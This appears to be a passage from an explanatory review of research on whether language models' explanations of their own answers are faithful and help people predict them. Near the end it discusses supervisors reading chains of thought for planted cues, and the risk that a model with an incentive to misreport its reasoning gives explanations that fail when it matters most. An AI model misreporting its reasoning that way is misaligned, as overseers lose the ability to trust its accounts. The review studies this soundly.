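An explanation can improve predictions without containing any inside information, because a predictor who relies on a sensible explanation of a sensible model will often be right. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, for example replacing GPT-5's explanation with Claude 4.5's. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

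| Model family | With its own explanations | With another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those from other models, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a reasonable account of the answer, which another capable model can also provide.

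Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behavior that is harder to guess. They searched for unexpected answers to realistic requests, had an AI investigator edit the requests, and measured how often the behavior still occurred. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained a piece of code containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs had the names "max" and "min", but the function used them differently from what those names suggest. Gemma usually stated the wrong range, and how often it did so depended on the names:

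| Names of the two inputs | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max and min | 87% |
| upper and lower | 57% |
| range and offset | 20% |
| a and b | 3% |

An explanation that said only that Gemma had made an arithmetic mistake would sound reasonable, but it wouldn't help anyone predict these results.

The researchers also asked models whether removing a planted cue would change their answers. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, whether or not the cue had mattered, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of results from such experiments. After this training, when the cue was a user's opinion about a personal dispute, the small model answered yes in 82% of the cases where the cue had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't.

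This training did not seem to give the model insight into its own workings. When the researchers trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen3-8B did. They got the same result with the roles reversed. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well, because the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

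These results conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues on self-knowledge, but the tests differed. Mayne and colleagues compared explanations from models without special training, whereas Karvonen and colleagues gave both models the same evidence about the model they had to predict. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found was also small. The choice of cases may matter too, because a plausible guess is more likely to be right about a diabetes prediction than about behavior that researchers selected for being unexpected.

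### Longer explanations and more confident readers

Most of these tests use language models as predictors, and explanations may help people less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, with and without seeing its explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
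| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose much more than accuracy. The gain in accuracy was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Language models acting as predictors gained far more accuracy, on average about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. A developer who tested explanations only on language models could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

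Participants' comments suggest why some explanations helped and others did not. One person read GPT-4's statement that US programs provide free or cheap school lunches, and used it to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question about lunches. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

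*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a language model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They tended to overestimate it. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers also varied the wording to express low, medium or high confidence. People's estimates became more accurate when the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. So a developer can reduce overconfidence by having the model express doubt when this probability is low.

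Steyvers and colleagues used older models, and most participants were not experts in the subjects of the questions, so they had to rely mostly on the explanation. Participants also judged whether the answer was correct, not whether the explanation described how the model reached it. An explanation could convey the right amount of doubt about an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it.

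### What the position paper proposes

High ratings for a language model's explanation are therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that comparing the model's explanation with a human one is often misleading too, because people can have different good reasons for the same judgement. Suppose two annotators both label a comment as hate speech, one because it contains a slur and the other because it contains a threat. If the model's explanation mentions only the threat, a benchmark that uses only the first annotator's explanation would give it the lowest possible score, even though it matches the second annotator's explanation perfectly.

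They recommend accepting several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous or subjective. They also want evaluators to consider expertise, since a doctor may spot an error in a medical explanation that convinces a lay reader.

They consider the usual fidelity tests unsuitable for language models as well. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also still label a review positive after an evaluator removes every positive word, because it can rely on what it learned in training. They grant that this last result could count against an explanation that gives those words as the reason.

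Researchers can deal with some of these problems. Karvonen and colleagues measured each behavior over 30 responses, which reduces the effect of randomness, and Mayne and colleagues drew most of their altered questions from real data instead of inventing them. Sensitivity to commas is harder to dismiss, because it may be part of the true explanation of an answer, even though few people would think to mention it.

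The position paper proposes evaluating explanations by their "actionability", meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. It suggests three uses for a language model's explanations:

- to put the results of other explanation methods into plain language, with a check that the model has not distorted them;
- to give a human decision-maker arguments to assess, such as the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis;
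- to present several points of view to people who are discussing a decision.

Actionability is not meant to replace fidelity. The paper states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary.

However, fidelity matters more for some of the three uses than for others. A doctor can check the evidence for a diagnosis against the patient's records and medical research, even if the language model arrived at the diagnosis in some other way. But the loan applicant needs to know what led to the refusal, and the paper offers no new test of fidelity. It also reports no experiments, so it is still unknown whether evaluating actionability would lead to better explanations.

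### The case for explanations that are not a trace

Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect a language model's explanation to trace its computation. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behavior that experiments can test. By this definition, "The model gets the range wrong because of the names max and min" is accurate if changing the names removes the error, whatever happens inside the network. This criterion is still user-independent, because anyone can run the model again and get roughly the same result.

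Imperfect explanations can also help people supervise a model. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be informative about dangerous behavior without exactly mirroring the model's computation. Young's results give this some support, since a supervisor reading the chains of thought would have found some reference to the planted cue in most cases, but far less often in the final answers.

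The evidence better supports using a model's explanations as clues than relying on them alone. The gains that Mayne and colleagues report are averages, which they warn may not provide enough assurance when safety depends on the worst case. Their tests also gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning. A model with such an incentive might produce explanations that work well on ordinary questions but fail on the most important ones.

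The applicant could use the bank's explanation as a clue. If the model's stated reason is a missed payment and she can prove that she paid on time, the bank can correct her file and run the model again, several times in case its answers vary. If the model now approves her, the explanation identified something that affected the decision. If it still refuses her and gives a new reason, she has corrected an error in her file but still doesn't know why she can't get the loan.
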